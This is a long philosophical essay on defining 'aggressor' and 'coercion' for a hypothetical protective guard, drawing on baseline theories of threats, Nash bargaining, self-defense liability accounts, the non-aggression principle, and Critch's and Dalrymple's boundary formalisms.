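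The main argument for moralized accounts comes from pairs of similar cases. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, described a private pharmacist who sells an urgently needed medicine for a reasonable $50, and a public pharmacist who must dispense it free but demands a $50 kickback. In both cases the customer pays $50 or goes without. Only the public pharmacist's customer seems to have a claim to a refund, because only he already had a right to the medicine. Garnett conceded that there will always be some non-moral difference between such cases, such as who pays the pharmacist's salary, but argued that it matters only because a difference in rights depends on it.

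The moral baseline also separates Neyman's watchman from the robber, although both would leave the other party below what it could otherwise expect. If Russia has no right to invade Poland and keep its weapons, destroying the weapons does not put Russia below the moral baseline, whereas the robber's victim has a right to both his money and his life. In a smaller example from Kiener, a police officer says "drop the gun or I will shoot," and on non-moralized views the officer coerces just as the robber does. But the moral test only helps if the designers have already decided what force the officer may use, which is a question in the ethics of self-defense.

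Blackmail shows that even a list of rights may not be enough to identify threats. Suppose Dev learns something true and embarrassing about Ada's business and tells her he will publish it unless she pays him. If he has a right to publish, Ada has no right to his silence, and refusing leaves her at the moral baseline. Yet his proposal is a threat in the ordinary sense. Stevens argued against moral baselines in general by noting that we call a blackmailer's proposal a threat whether he would reveal an affair to the press, which he should not do, or a crime to the police, which he should. Kiener reports that some defenders of moralized views therefore also count a proposal as illegitimate if it unduly connects an otherwise permissible act to the demand. To protect critics without protecting blackmailers, the guard needs rules about what people may do and about what they may demand for not doing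 it.

People can also feel coerced when nobody proposes to violate their rights. Garnett's examples include a man who will leave his devoted girlfriend unless she abandons her religious community, and a buyer who pays a desperately poor person $1,000 for a kidney. He concluded that "coercion" stands for two overlapping concepts. One refers to a kind of wrong and needs a moralized analysis, while the other refers to a bad feature of a life dominated by someone else's will. The second concept may be useful to a social reformer, but it seems a poor basis for a defense exception, because it would permit force against the boyfriend for ending a relationship that he has every right to end.

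### Zimmerman's account without rights

Zimmerman objected that a moralized definition makes the word "coercive" useless in the disputes where people most want to use it. Socialists and defenders of capitalism argue about whether low wages are coercive because they think the answer bears on whether low wages are wrong. If "coercive" already meant "in violation of the worker's rights", they would have to settle the rights first, and the word would then add nothing to the argument. He also thought that a moralized account misidentifies what is wrong with coercion, which is that it undermines freedom. A broken obligation is a separate complaint.

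His own account starts from the expected baseline and accepts that the slave owner is making an offer. An offer can still be coercive if two further conditions hold:

1. There is some other starting position that the recipient would strongly prefer to the actual one, and it is historically, technologically and economically feasible.
2. The proposer actively prevents the recipient from being in it.

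Freedom is a feasible alternative for the slave, and the owner prevents it. Zimmerman illustrated the second condition, prevention, with two factory owners on an island. The first kidnaps a man from the mainland, abandons him on the beach, and the next day offers him a terrible job that will keep him from starving. The second, who had no part in the kidnapping, finds the man on the beach and makes the same offer. Zimmerman argued that both exploit him but only the kidnapper coerces him.

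This is the most promising attempt to define coercive proposals without entitlements, because prevention looks like an ordinary causal notion. An editor of the journal that published the paper tested it with two cases. In the first, a man steals the car that his neighbor needs to earn a living, then offers to return it if the neighbor does a disagreeable task. In the second, the neighbor had stolen the car from the man years earlier, and the man takes it back before making the same offer. Both men prevent the neighbor from having the car, so Zimmerman's account treats them alike. Zimmerman admitted that he had no clear intuition about the second man, and said that a good enough theory can require us to give up some intuitions, "but not too many". A designer has less freedom than a philosopher to give up intuitions here. If the guard applied this account, it would class an owner as a coercer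 for recovering his own property and then naming terms for lending it.

Prevention is also hard to define in trade. Zimmerman was inclined to say that a man who quietly corners the market in penicillin and then charges an outrageous price coerces his customers, but that a man whose stock happens to be the only one left after an accident does not. Suppose Cora takes most of Ada's customers and then offers her a poorly paid job. Ada would strongly prefer to be back where she was before Cora arrived, that situation was feasible, and Cora's shop ended it. It is hard to explain why Cora merely competed and did not "prevent" anything without mentioning her right to open a shop. Zimmerman considered requiring an intention to make the recipient vulnerable. He thought this explained why a prosecutor who brings an inflated charge to force a plea bargain coerces the defendant, while one who believes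 in the charge does not. But he was unsure whether coercion always requires such an intention. This requirement would clear Cora only if she had no thought of hiring Ada when she opened her shop.

### Looking at the coercer's power

Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, traced the baseline problem to theories that define coercion by what happens to the victim. Such theories need a baseline to tell a gunman from a bookseller who demands a very high price for a first edition of *On Liberty*, since both say "pay or else". Anderson proposed looking instead at what the coercer can do: the damage guns cause, how the gunman got his, whether he is likely to use it, and who might stop or punish him. A guard could observe these facts, and the bookseller has no comparable power.

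This account works well for robbers. But the guard can't use it to determine whether the person holding the gun is entitled to make the demand, so it groups the police officer, and the guard itself, with the robber. Anderson wanted to identify coercion without making moral judgments, but acknowledged reasons to doubt that a completely non-moralized account is possible. The account also has to specify which powers count. If they include the power to ruin someone's reputation, Dev has a great deal of it, and if they don't, blackmail no longer counts as coercion.

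The American legal theorist Robert Hale argued in 1923 that a property right restricts what everyone else can do, because it is a right to exclude others and the state enforces it by force. On this view, all market bargaining is coercive. Ada, for example, coerces her customers into paying for bread, because the police would come if they took it without paying.

In 2026 the philosopher Matt Zwolinski replied to Hale, and described his argument in the post *Are Markets Coercive?*. He noted that Hale's reasoning applies equally to rights over one's own body, so a person who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who needs it. If coercion is everywhere, Zwolinski argued, we cannot use the concept to pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism. Hale compares a buyer's position with a baseline in which nobody may exclude him from anything. Everyone is always below that baseline,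 so it is useless for choosing whom to stop.

Zwolinski thought the libertarian view, which defines voluntary exchange as non-coercive, could not explain why competitive markets are better than monopolies. Like Hale, he identified coercion without appealing to rights or other moral judgments, and then asked how much it matters. He found it worrying in a company town where one employer controls every job, but usually not in a competitive market with a decent safety net. How worrying it is depends on whether people have alternatives, whether their vital interests are safe, and whether power is dispersed. A guard could use this approach only if somebody decided which interests are vital and how worrying a proposal must be before force is allowed.

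### Threats in game theory

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the game theorist Thomas Schelling treated a threat as a commitment to do something that one would prefer not to do when the time came, a definition that doesn't refer to rights or power. A robber whose victim refuses to pay usually gains nothing by shooting him and risks a murder charge, so his threat works only if the victim believes that he will shoot anyway. Someone who gives a warning is describing what he would want to do in any case.

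Nozick drew a similar line with the example of an employer who announces that he will close his business if the workers vote for a union. According to another 2026 handout, also titled *Coercion*, the employer is threatening the workers if he would rather stay open, and warning them if he would rather close and speaks only to inform them. The handout marks as disputed the case in which he really would close but makes the announcement to influence the vote.

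Schelling's test needs only the proposer's preferences and some means of commitment, but it gives odd results as a test for aggressors. It counts a slave owner who enjoys beating people as giving a warning, and one who dislikes it but uses it for leverage as making a threat. It also counts hard bargaining as a threat. Suppose Cora would pay $60,000 rather than lose Ada's lease but says she will pay no more than $40,000. By this test she is threatening Ada, because she has committed to walking away when she would prefer not to. The test also counts the watchman as making a threat if it would rather not bear the cost of destroying Russia's weapons.

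The mathematician John Nash put threats into a formal model in 1953. Two players can gain by cooperating, but first each commits to what it will do if they fail to agree. Nash's solution then divides the gains from agreement over those disagreement payoffs. When the players can transfer money freely, each receives its disagreement payoff plus half of the remaining gain. If the total available is S, and Cora and Ada would get C and A without an agreement, Cora's share is

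C + (S − C − A)/2 = (S + C − A)/2.

Cora therefore wants to make C − A as large as possible, and she will accept a loss if it causes Ada a larger one.

Suppose the two shops could earn an extra $100,000 by merging. If talks fail and each carries on as before, neither earns anything extra, so they split the gain equally at $50,000 each. Now suppose Cora can commit herself to hiring someone to smash up Ada's shop if talks fail, at a cost of $10,000 to herself and $40,000 to Ada. Cora's share rises to (100,000 − 10,000 + 40,000)/2 = $65,000, and Ada's falls to $35,000. Ada agrees to this split, so her shop is not smashed up.

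Cora could get the same result by threatening a price war that would cost her $10,000 and Ada $40,000. The equations are identical, so the model cannot explain why a guard should stop her from threatening to smash up the shop but not from threatening a price war. The model also doesn't identify who is making a threat, because Nash calls each player's planned response to a failure to agree a "threat", even if the player plans only to go home. To say that Cora extracted $15,000, we must compare her $65,000 with the $50,000 she would have received if failure to agree had left both shops alone, and the model does not supply that comparison. If Cora were already having Ada's shop smashed up every month, failure to agree would mean that the smashing continued, and her promise to stop would look like a concession.

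Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer made the default explicit in their work on "safe Pareto improvements" (2022). They asked whether players who hand a game over to representatives can change the representatives' instructions so that everyone is certain to do at least as well as by default. The default is that each representative plays the original game as well as it can. An arrangement could qualify by making carried-out threats less destructive while the victim gives in just as often. Both sides would then do better than the default, but the default may already include extortion. Researchers who define harm with causal models must likewise choose a default level of utility.

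The default for Ada's guard would have to specify what others may do to her when she refuses a deal. A plausible version lets them stop trading with her, undercut her prices or publish the truth about her, but not break her windows or charge her for keeping quiet. This is much shorter than an account of everything people care about, but it is still a list of entitlements, and neither Ada's preferences nor Cora's determine what goes on it.

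## Who counts as the aggressor in the ethics of self-defense

Ada's guard can use a list of entitlements to determine what Ben may not do to her. The guard also has to know whom it may hurt to protect her, and whether that includes people who endanger her by accident, by mistake or for a good reason. Moral philosophers discuss such cases in terms of liability. A person is liable to defensive force if using it on him in the circumstances does not wrong him.

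The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes harming someone who is liable to harm from harming someone as the lesser evil. An engineer may divert a runaway trolley that would kill five people onto a track where it will kill one workman, but the workman keeps his right not to be killed, and many people think he is owed compensation. A would-be murderer killed in self-defense has no grounds for complaint, is owed no compensation and was not permitted to fight back. The defense exception treats an aggressor like the would-be murderer, so in the guard's rules "aggressor" must mean something close to "person liable to defensive force".

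### The standard cases

Many of the cases come from *Self-Defense* (Thomson 1991). In one, a man who has long hated Ada tries to run her down with a truck in a meadow, and she can save herself only by blowing up the truck, with him inside, using an antitank gun. In a variant, the driver is not at fault because a villain has just injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. In another case, Ada is sunbathing on her deck when a villain pushes a picnicker off the cliff above. The picnicker will crush her and survive unless she shifts her awning, which will send him past the deck to the road below.

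A bystander may also be in the way. A gunman is chasing Ada, and her only escape is a narrow bridge where a man is standing. If she runs across, she will knock him into the valley. Eli in the doorway is a milder example. Wallerstein (2005) held that a person's mere presence does not make him an aggressor, even if it impedes the defender.

The hardest case is an attacker who is justified in attacking. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan 2005) describes a pilot in a just war who is about to bomb a military facility on the enemy's border. The blast will kill civilians just across the border in a neutral country, who have an anti-aircraft gun they could use against the pilot. By stipulation, the military gain is large enough to justify the civilians' deaths.

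A guard that could only predict events might count whoever is about to cause the harm as the aggressor. That rule would include the hostile driver, the drugged driver, the picnicker and the pilot, and exclude the man on the bridge. But it would also include Ada once she aims her antitank gun. Thomson imagined that the hostile driver has an antitank gun too, shoots first, and pleads self-defense because his victim was going to kill him. She called this plea "a bad joke". No major account accepts the plea, but this rule gives the driver and his victim the same standing.

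The rule also misses people most accounts would include. A man who blocks the exit of a burning building out of spite seems liable to force, even though he did not start the fire. In one of McMahan's examples, an official supplies dishonest legal arguments that lead to the torture of an innocent suspect. McMahan thought the suspect could harm the official without wronging him if that were the only way to prevent the torture.

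### Six accounts of liability

Thomson kept the prediction but added Ada's right, other things being equal, that others not kill her. If someone will otherwise violate that right, he has no right that she not kill him, so she may kill him. The hostile driver cannot plead self-defense against Ada because he has already lost that right, so she would not violate it by killing him. Thomson argued that people can violate a right without being at fault. The drugged driver, for example, has an excellent excuse for killing Ada but no permission to do it. More controversially, Thomson also argued that people can violate a right without acting, so Ada may deflect the picnicker too.

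Several critics replied that a falling stone would then violate rights too. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that Thomson could avoid this by limiting her claim to moral agents. The philosopher Helen Frowe raises a harder problem. If the spiteful man at the fire exit violates a right simply through his causal role, then someone who blocks the exit without knowing it violates the same right. But Thomson did not think Ada could permissibly kill an innocent person for being in the way.

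Otsuka (1994), in *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, grouped the picnicker with the bystanders. He distinguished an innocent aggressor from an innocent threat, where "threat" means a danger. According to Smith (2023), in *Refuting Otsukas MET*, an innocent aggressor intends to harm you because of something outside his control, such as mental illness, while an innocent threat endangers you only by being where he is, and did not choose to be there.

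Otsuka argued in three steps that you may not kill a person whose falling body endangers you. In the first case, a runaway trolley is heading for you, and you can stop it only with a grenade that will also kill a person lying beside the track. He thought you may not throw it. In the second case, the same person is inside the trolley. Otsuka thought this should make no moral difference, so you still may not throw the grenade. In the third case, there is no trolley, and the person himself is falling toward you. Otsuka saw no reason why you could kill him now if you could not kill him inside the trolley. Opponents usually attack the first step, since the death beside the track is only a side effect of destroying the trolley.

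Otsuka and McMahan both base liability on moral responsibility. *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing* (Otsuka 2013) describes a foreign dignitary who sees a convincing hologram of a pistol on your hand as you reach out to greet her, and draws a gun to save her life. She is not to blame, but she is of sound mind, controls what she does, and knows that shooting people is dangerous, so Otsuka thought you may shoot her first.

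McMahan counts a person as liable to defensive harm if he is morally responsible for an unjust threat and lacks an objective justification for what he does. A threat is unjust if its victim is not liable to the harm and has not consented to it. His most disputed example is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver chose to drive knowing that it carries a small risk to others, so if one of them must die, McMahan thought it fairer that the driver should. The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that the pedestrian also chose to walk beside a road. McMahan thought that a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because making calls is not a risky kind of activity. The driver and the phone's owner differ mainly in how improbable their bad luck was, which seems a weak reason for permitting someone to kill one but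 not the other.

Ferzan's *Culpable Aggression* (2012) counts only blameworthy people as aggressors. On her account, an aggressor intends to kill the defender, or is reckless about doing so, without justification or excuse. Someone who knowingly leads the defender to believe they face such an attack also counts, such as a prankster who points a realistic toy gun and shouts a death threat. Her account excludes everyone who endangers Ada blamelessly, including both the drugged driver and the careful one. McMahan described an earlier version of Ferzan's view as holding that force against such people is at most excusable.

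McMahan considered whether blame alone could make a person liable to be killed. Suppose a villain pulls the trigger of a gun that he does not know is empty. He endangers nobody, yet it is hard to believe that killing him would wrong him. But if blame is enough in his case, it might also be enough for a man who would kill you if he could, who tried to kill someone last year, or who is merely nasty. McMahan could find no principled place to draw the line, so he tentatively kept the requirement that a liable person have helped cause an actual threat.

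Jonathan Quong thinks an attacker's liability depends on how he treats his victim. The dignitary is liable because she acts as if you had no right against being shot. The careful driver is not liable, because everyone benefits from a practice that permits careful driving, and so nobody has a right that others refrain from it. David Clark replied in 2026 that this excuses too much, since a person can also become liable through a mistake about whether his act endangers anyone. Quong still allows Ada to kill the picnicker, because he thinks people may give their own lives extra weight. For the same reason, the picnicker may defend himself against her.

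Frowe's account also depends on responsibility, but she resists limits that would protect people further back in the causal chain. In one of her cases, one woman makes arrows, a second poisons them, and a man shoots them at the victim. Frowe thinks the victim may shoot either woman if that is the only way to survive. She has also argued, against Otsuka, that it is permissible to kill innocent threats such as the picnicker.

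All six accounts count the hostile driver as liable and, at least when one life is at stake against another, protect the man on the bridge. They disagree about the people between these extremes.

| Account | Who is liable | Drugged driver and picnicker | Careful driver | Value input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson | Whoever will otherwise violate the victim's right | Victim may kill them | Victim may kill him | Entitlements |
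| Otsuka | Whoever is morally responsible for endangering an innocent person | Victim may not kill them | Liable | Entitlements |
| McMahan | Whoever is responsible, without justification, for an unjust threat | Not liable | Liable | Entitlements, and a full weighing if the attack may be justified |
| Ferzan | Whoever is to blame for an attack or for the appearance of one | Not liable | Not liable | Entitlements and standards of blame, and a full weighing if the attack may be justified |
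| Quong | Whoever responsibly treats the victim as lacking a right she has | Not liable, but victim may kill them | Not liable, but victim may kill him | Entitlements, some of them based on social costs and benefits |
| Frowe | Whoever is responsible for an unjust threat, directly or through others | Not liable, but victim may kill them | Liable | Entitlements, and a full weighing if the attack may be justified |

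No account lets us identify the aggressor from Ada's interests alone. Thomson's requires the least information about the attacker's mind, but it still requires a list of rights and a ranking of them, because she held that you may kill to keep your life but not to keep your hat. The accounts based on responsibility also depend on the attacker's sanity, control and knowledge. These are largely factual matters, but a guard with two seconds to act will often be unable to judge them.

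McMahan's definition also looks circular, because an unjust threat is one to which the victim is not liable, and he defines liability in terms of unjust threats. This circularity is harmless if everyone starts with their rights intact. If Ben then threatens Ada, his threat is unjust because she has forfeited no rights. That makes him liable to the threat she poses when she resists, so her threat is not unjust.

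### The pilot and the guard

The pilot's case requires much more. On McMahan's account, the pilot's liability depends on whether the war is just and whether destroying the facility is worth the civilians' lives, and only a full weighing of values can settle those questions. Some philosophers avoid this weighing by holding that a justified attacker is liable anyway, because his victims have done nothing to lose their rights. McMahan disagreed. He held that the pilot is not liable, but that the civilians may shoot him down to avoid being wronged, and that he may bomb them first to protect himself.

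Frowe's view is stricter. In a version of the trolley case, the workman can kill the engineer with a grenade before she diverts the trolley away from five people and onto him. Frowe argued that he may not kill her, or even stop her harmlessly, because morality requires her to save the five.

These disagreements matter more for a guard than for Ada, because the guard is always a third party. Thomson thought a stranger may generally do for Ada whatever she may do to save her own life. She rejected the view that people may use such force only for themselves and those they love, because a person whom nobody loved might then be left to die. But on Quong's account, Ada may kill the picnicker because she may favor her own life, and a stranger has no such reason to favor hers. A guard that protects everyone equally would therefore have to let the picnicker fall on her. In the pilot's case, McMahan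 held that third parties must not intervene.

A cautious designer could limit the defense exception to people whom all six accounts count as liable, roughly the culpable, unjustified attackers. The guard would then rarely kill anyone protected by a major account, but it would do nothing about the drugged driver. It would still need a list of Ada's rights.

### Who used force first

Defenders often strike first, so the aggressor isn't always whoever used force first. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, pointed out that self-defense is preemptive, because it comes before the act it is meant to prevent. Defining the aggressor by who used force first may seem simpler than judging rights and blame, since a camera can record the order of events, but it would make Ada the aggressor for firing at the truck before it touches her. If threatening force also counts, the guard must decide which approaching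 people are threatening force, and customers walk toward Ada all day.

People can also provoke someone else into striking first. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man who wants to punch his rival, so he insults the rival's mother, waits for him to raise his fist, and then hits him in "self-defense". Ferzan argued that the rival may not throw the punch, but that the man who provoked it may not defend himself either. Lisa Hecht found this too harsh on provocateurs. If an insult foreseeably brings a lethal response, the provocateur may not defend himself under Ferzan's rule, but someone who starts with a punch, which is a worse wrong, may still defend himself against a lethal response.

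The order of events may not identify the aggressor, even when it is clear and nobody has provoked anyone. Ada and her neighbor Finn each sincerely believe they own a narrow strip of land between their yards. On Monday Finn finds Ada on it, asks her to leave and, when she refuses, pushes her off. On Tuesday Ada finds Finn there and does the same to him, pushing just as hard. Apart from the dates and the swapped names, a record of every movement and bruise would be the same for both days.

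The first-force rule makes Finn the aggressor because he pushed on Monday. But if the strip belongs to Finn, he was removing a trespasser, and Ada attacked him on his own land on Tuesday. If it belongs to Ada, Finn is the aggressor on both days. Looking at their interests doesn't help, because each is worse off without the strip. A guard assigned to Ada and an identical one assigned to Finn would each see its own client under attack.

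A disagreement between Otsuka and Quong raises the same issue with lives at stake. A meteor is about to hit you, and the only shelter is a tiny car in which somebody has put a stranger without his consent. If the car is yours, Quong thinks you may pull the stranger out, though he will die. Otsuka was unsure about that, but he was sure that you may not if the car is the stranger's. Your movements and the stranger's would be the same in both cases.

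### The non-aggression principle

Many libertarians base their politics on a rule against starting violence. In *For a New Liberty* (1973), the economist Murray Rothbard stated as an axiom that no one may aggress against another's person or property, and defined aggression as the initiation of physical violence or the threat of it. Because the rule covers property, anyone who applies it must already know who owns what, even though it sounds like a rule that people accept whatever their politics.

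Matt Zwolinski, who sympathizes with libertarianism, made this objection in 2013. Someone is crossing an empty field when a man jumps out of the bushes and clubs him. The man with the club looks like the aggressor, but on the libertarian view this depends on who owns the field, because the walker may be trespassing. The non-aggression principle therefore cannot be the foundation of a theory of property. A socialist who thinks the field belongs to everyone could accept the same principle and apply it against the man who fenced the field.

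Rothbard knew that his definition depended on property titles. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) he wrote that a spectator who sees one man seize a watch from another cannot tell whether the first man is a thief or the owner taking back stolen property. Zimmerman's account of coercion had the same problem in the case of the man who takes back his car.

The economist Ronald Coase raised a related difficulty in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). When A harms B, people usually ask how to restrain A, but restraining A harms A. Coase discussed an English case from 1879 in which a doctor built a consulting room against the wall of a confectioner's kitchen and then complained that noise from the machinery kept him from working. The machinery harmed the doctor, but stopping it would harm the confectioner, and there would have been no conflict if the doctor had built elsewhere. Coase thought the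 problem was to avoid the more serious harm.

Coase's point about nuisances also applies to any definition of aggression based on harm. The guard harms the robber by stopping him, and whichever neighbor the guard removes from the strip loses the use of it. If we think the robber's loss should not count against stopping him, the reason must be something other than the harm itself.

One reply, from the legal scholar Richard Epstein in 1973, is that ordinary causal language already shows who did what to whom, since "A hit B" does not mean the same as "B hit A". This works for a punch in the street but does not help with the strip, because Finn and Ada pushed each other.

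A stronger libertarian reply is that Coase was right about harm, but aggression is not a kind of harm. Aggression is the invasion of what someone owns, and ownership depends on history: who first put a thing to use, and who later received it by gift or sale. Rothbard applied this to noise in an essay on air pollution, also from 1982. He argued that someone who was making noise before anyone used the neighboring land has acquired a right to continue, even if a newcomer objects. The confectioner should have won under this rule, though the court decided for the doctor. The guard would find the aggressor on the strip by looking up who first farmed or fenced it and whether that person ever sold it.

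This is a serious answer. If it works, a guard's designer could define "aggressor" using only a rule for acquiring things, a rule for transferring them, and good records. The guard would never have to compare Ada's happiness with Finn's. The answer is most convincing for bodies, since people rarely dispute whose body is whose.

But the rule of first use is a view about who ought to have what, and some people who accept most other entitlements reject it. Otsuka described two shipwrecked swimmers and a life preserver that floats past. One grabs it because it is nearer to him. Otsuka thought the other has an equal claim, may insist on tossing a coin, and may pull the preserver away if he wins. Quong thinks a person who arrives first at a spot in a public park has a presumptive claim to stay there. If the second swimmer won the toss and tried to pull the preserver away, a guard built on Quong's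 principle would stop him, and a guard built on Otsuka's would help him.

The rule also leaves open questions such as how much land a person acquires by fencing part of it, and what to do when an early owner took the land by force, as has happened in much of the world. If the designer used local property law instead, the guard would have to wait for a court to rule on the strip. In the meantime, it could keep Ada and Finn from hitting each other, but it would still have to decide whether either may stand on it.

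## Definitions built on the boundaries of living systems

Since the rule of first use works best for bodies, a designer could start with bodies and try to describe mathematically the boundary between a living thing and its surroundings. An attack on Ada would then be an event that crosses this boundary in the wrong way, and her guard might need no theory of property or trade. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, supplied the mathematics behind most of these proposals. He wanted a notion that would fit a cell, a person and a nation. He also thought the preference for preserving boundaries was special, because people who want very different things could still check whether a boundary is intact.

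### Measuring what gets in

Critch treated the world as a series of complete states, one for each moment, and divided each state into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of the organism, and the environment, E, is everything outside it. The boundary between them has an active part, A, which the viscera mainly control, and a passive part, P, which the environment mainly controls. In Ada's case, V includes her brain and blood, A includes the movements of her hands and mouth, and P includes what is happening at her eyes and ears.

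If the boundary were perfect, outside events would affect Ada's inside only by first changing P. Real boundaries leak, and Critch measured the leak with conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that learning Y tells you about X when you already know Z. If a prime marks the next moment, then

infiltration = Agg I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P),

where "Agg" combines the values for all moments, for example by averaging them or taking the largest. Infiltration is zero if somebody who knows Ada's present state completely, including what is reaching her senses, could not predict her next state any better by also knowing her surroundings. Exfiltration is the corresponding quantity in the outward direction, I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E).

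Critch called a boundary with low infiltration and exfiltration an approximate directed Markov blanket. He also required a living system to make decisions that keep both low, so a sealed jar does not count as a living system.

To see what infiltration records, suppose someone flips a fair coin and loads a dart with a drug if it lands heads. The dart hits Ada, who cannot see or feel whether it contains anything. A moment later, the state of her blood matches the coin 89% of the time. The coin flip starts out as one full bit of uncertainty. For someone who then tests Ada's blood, the remaining uncertainty is

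0.11 × log₂(1/0.11) + 0.89 × log₂(1/0.89) ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5 bit,

so infiltration in that moment is about 0.5 bit. The calculation is the same whether the drug is a poison or a medicine. If Ada had read the result of the coin flip in a letter, it would have reached her through P, and infiltration would be zero however much the news upset her.

Infiltration is also a poor guide to how serious an event is. If the attacker loads the dart on one day in a thousand, infiltration is only about 0.011 bit per day, even if Ada's blood always matches the dart. If he is certain to load it, infiltration is zero, because someone who knows the odds learns nothing about the dart from her blood. Background radiation that makes tiny random changes in her cells every day could have higher infiltration than a rare murder.

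These odds come from a probability distribution over possible histories of the world, and somebody has to choose that distribution. In a model where nothing ever happens to Ada, almost any region near her would look well bounded.

### Crossings that the organism decides on

Because infiltration is the same for poison and medicine, Critch needed another way to tell a violation from a welcome crossing. He used the organism's decision rule, a function that takes V, A and P and gives the probabilities of V′ and A′. The rule leaves out E, so it can describe Ada perfectly only if infiltration is zero. One way to measure the rule's error is the average extra surprise of someone who predicts Ada from the rule instead of from the true probabilities. By that measure, infiltration in any moment equals the smallest error any decision rule could have.

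Critch used the example of two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, which can open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex opens up in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Whether the crossing is a violation depends on how it came about, regardless of whether it benefits Bailey.

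This test works for the surgeon Ada hires, because Ada listens to the explanation, decides to have the operation, and lies down on the table. When the robber cuts her, the cut does not follow from anything she decided. A guard could use a record of causes to tell the two cases apart, without a list of rights or an opinion about whether surgery is good for her. The test also counts a surgeon who operates after she refuses as violating her boundary, though other cases are harder.

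| What happens to Ada | Did her decision rule lead to the crossing? | What most people would call it |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon she hired removes a tumor | Yes | Treatment |
| A robber stabs her | No | Attack |
| A surgeon saves her life while she is unconscious | No | Treatment |
| A thief takes her kidney while she is unconscious | No | Attack |
| Ben, posing as a surgeon, cuts her with her signed consent | Yes | Attack |
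| Ben says he will burn down her shop unless she swallows a pill, and she swallows it | Yes | Attack |

While Ada is unconscious, her decision rule produces no choices, so the definition gives the same result for the emergency surgeon and the kidney thief. A designer could ask what she would have chosen if awake, but that requires a model of what she wants. Critch's account of being alive includes continuing to exist as a decision-maker, so the designer could instead ask whether crossing her boundary helps Ada go on making decisions. That test would clear the emergency surgeon, but it might not count strongly against the thief, because people can live for decades with one kidney.

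Ben's lie reaches Ada through her ears, and her decision rule responds to it just as it would to the truth. To exclude lies, a designer must say what information she needs for a decision to count. Requiring complete information would classify every surgeon as an attacker, since no patient learns everything her surgeon knows. The pill case requires a baseline to distinguish it from an honest deal, because Ada swallows the pill only to avoid something worse, and people accept honest deals for that reason too.

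Critch pointed to the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as a clear account of how a powerful non-human institution, in this case science, should treat people. The report requires that subjects receive adequate information, understand it, and agree without coercion or undue influence. It also asks researchers to protect people who cannot decide for themselves. These requirements address all of the hard cases in the table, but they are norms about how others ought to obtain a decision from Ada and don't follow from her decision rule.

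In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple relied on "boundary protocols" to keep an overzealous guard from intervening when a patient has consented. He thought that Critch's full vision of these protocols would be strictly better than his own version of boundaries if it worked out, but he did not see how to fill in the mathematics. He ultimately wanted to formalize injunctions, taken from the moral philosopher Garrett Cullity, against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding humans from cooperation. He was therefore trying to translate a small part of ethics into the language of causes and information, rather than avoid ethics altogether.

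### Piercing as a failure of prediction

In a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a reader asked what it means to "pierce" a membrane and listed seven cases. Dalrymple replied that a boundary divides an abstract causal model, which simplifies a more detailed physical model of the world. He defined piercing the boundary as causing the abstract model to make larger prediction errors, compared with the best model that has the same parts but lets influences cross between them freely.

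The comparison matters because Ada may be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to anyone crossing her boundary. If she chose her lunch at random, for example, both models would make the same errors about lunch, and these errors would cancel out. If we measure error by surprise, the gap in error between the best models of the two kinds is the same conditional mutual information that Critch used for infiltration. Dalrymple's important addition was causation, which means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the person had acted otherwise.

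Dalrymple thought that speech that distracts you probably does not pierce your boundary, because the abstract model already includes information that arrives through the senses. A sound would pierce it only if it caused damage that we can't describe well as a change in your mental state, or went beyond the conditions the model covers. He thought that giving you free food probably does not pierce it if you have your usual control over whether to accept. He said that withholding a cure from a dying person definitely does not, because omitting a beneficial act has no counterfactual impact. Another commenter asked whether he was sure of this even when the disease is about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it.

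Someone who destroyed all your food without touching you would almost surely not pierce your boundary. Dalrymple concluded that a safe system would also need a few positive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the air breathable.

This definition counts Cora, Dev and Eli as innocent without any list of rights, because Cora's shop, Dev's article and Eli's presence in the doorway leave Ada's senses, movements and decisions working much as the model predicts. But it also counts the man who hides her insulin as innocent, at least until she falls ill for lack of it, and a burglar who empties the till while she is asleep at home. Another commenter said that the answer to such cases depends on how far out the membrane goes, and therefore on "how much of the law is included", but a membrane that includes property law is a list of entitlements.

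That commenter also suspected that whether a boundary has been pierced is not entirely objective. The commenter argued that easily distracted people should usually become less distractible, because anyone who lets others declare their own boundaries is easy to exploit. But society has agreed that nobody should blow an airhorn in your ear. A guard could learn this agreement, though it is a social convention and not a fact about hearing.

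### "Typical" as a baseline

Two of Dalrymple's judgments depend on what is typical. Enclosing your house in concrete while you are inside probably pierces your boundary, because in the abstract model people can walk to nearby streets. But if you are already effectively a prisoner, more concrete adds no error to the model. Nozick's slave owner example raised the same difficulty for the expected baseline. A guard on duty when someone first walled Ada in would have stopped it, but a guard that arrived a year later would see nothing unusual in a second wall.

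The other ruling concerns advertising. If Ada has just seen an advertisement that makes her willing to accept a bad trade, offering her that trade definitely does not pierce her boundary, because you did not corrupt her judgment. If you show her the advertisement yourself, the answer is "maybe". Dalrymple thought the advertisement would not pierce her boundary if it influenced her as ordinary human interactions do, but that an unprecedented kind of stimulus would. He admitted that existing advertising methods were "already pretty bad" and called this a weak point of the whole concept.

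The weakness comes from the baseline. A model trained on how people typically influence one another will treat every established form of manipulation as normal. If a new form becomes common enough and the designers update the model, the model will treat that form as normal too.

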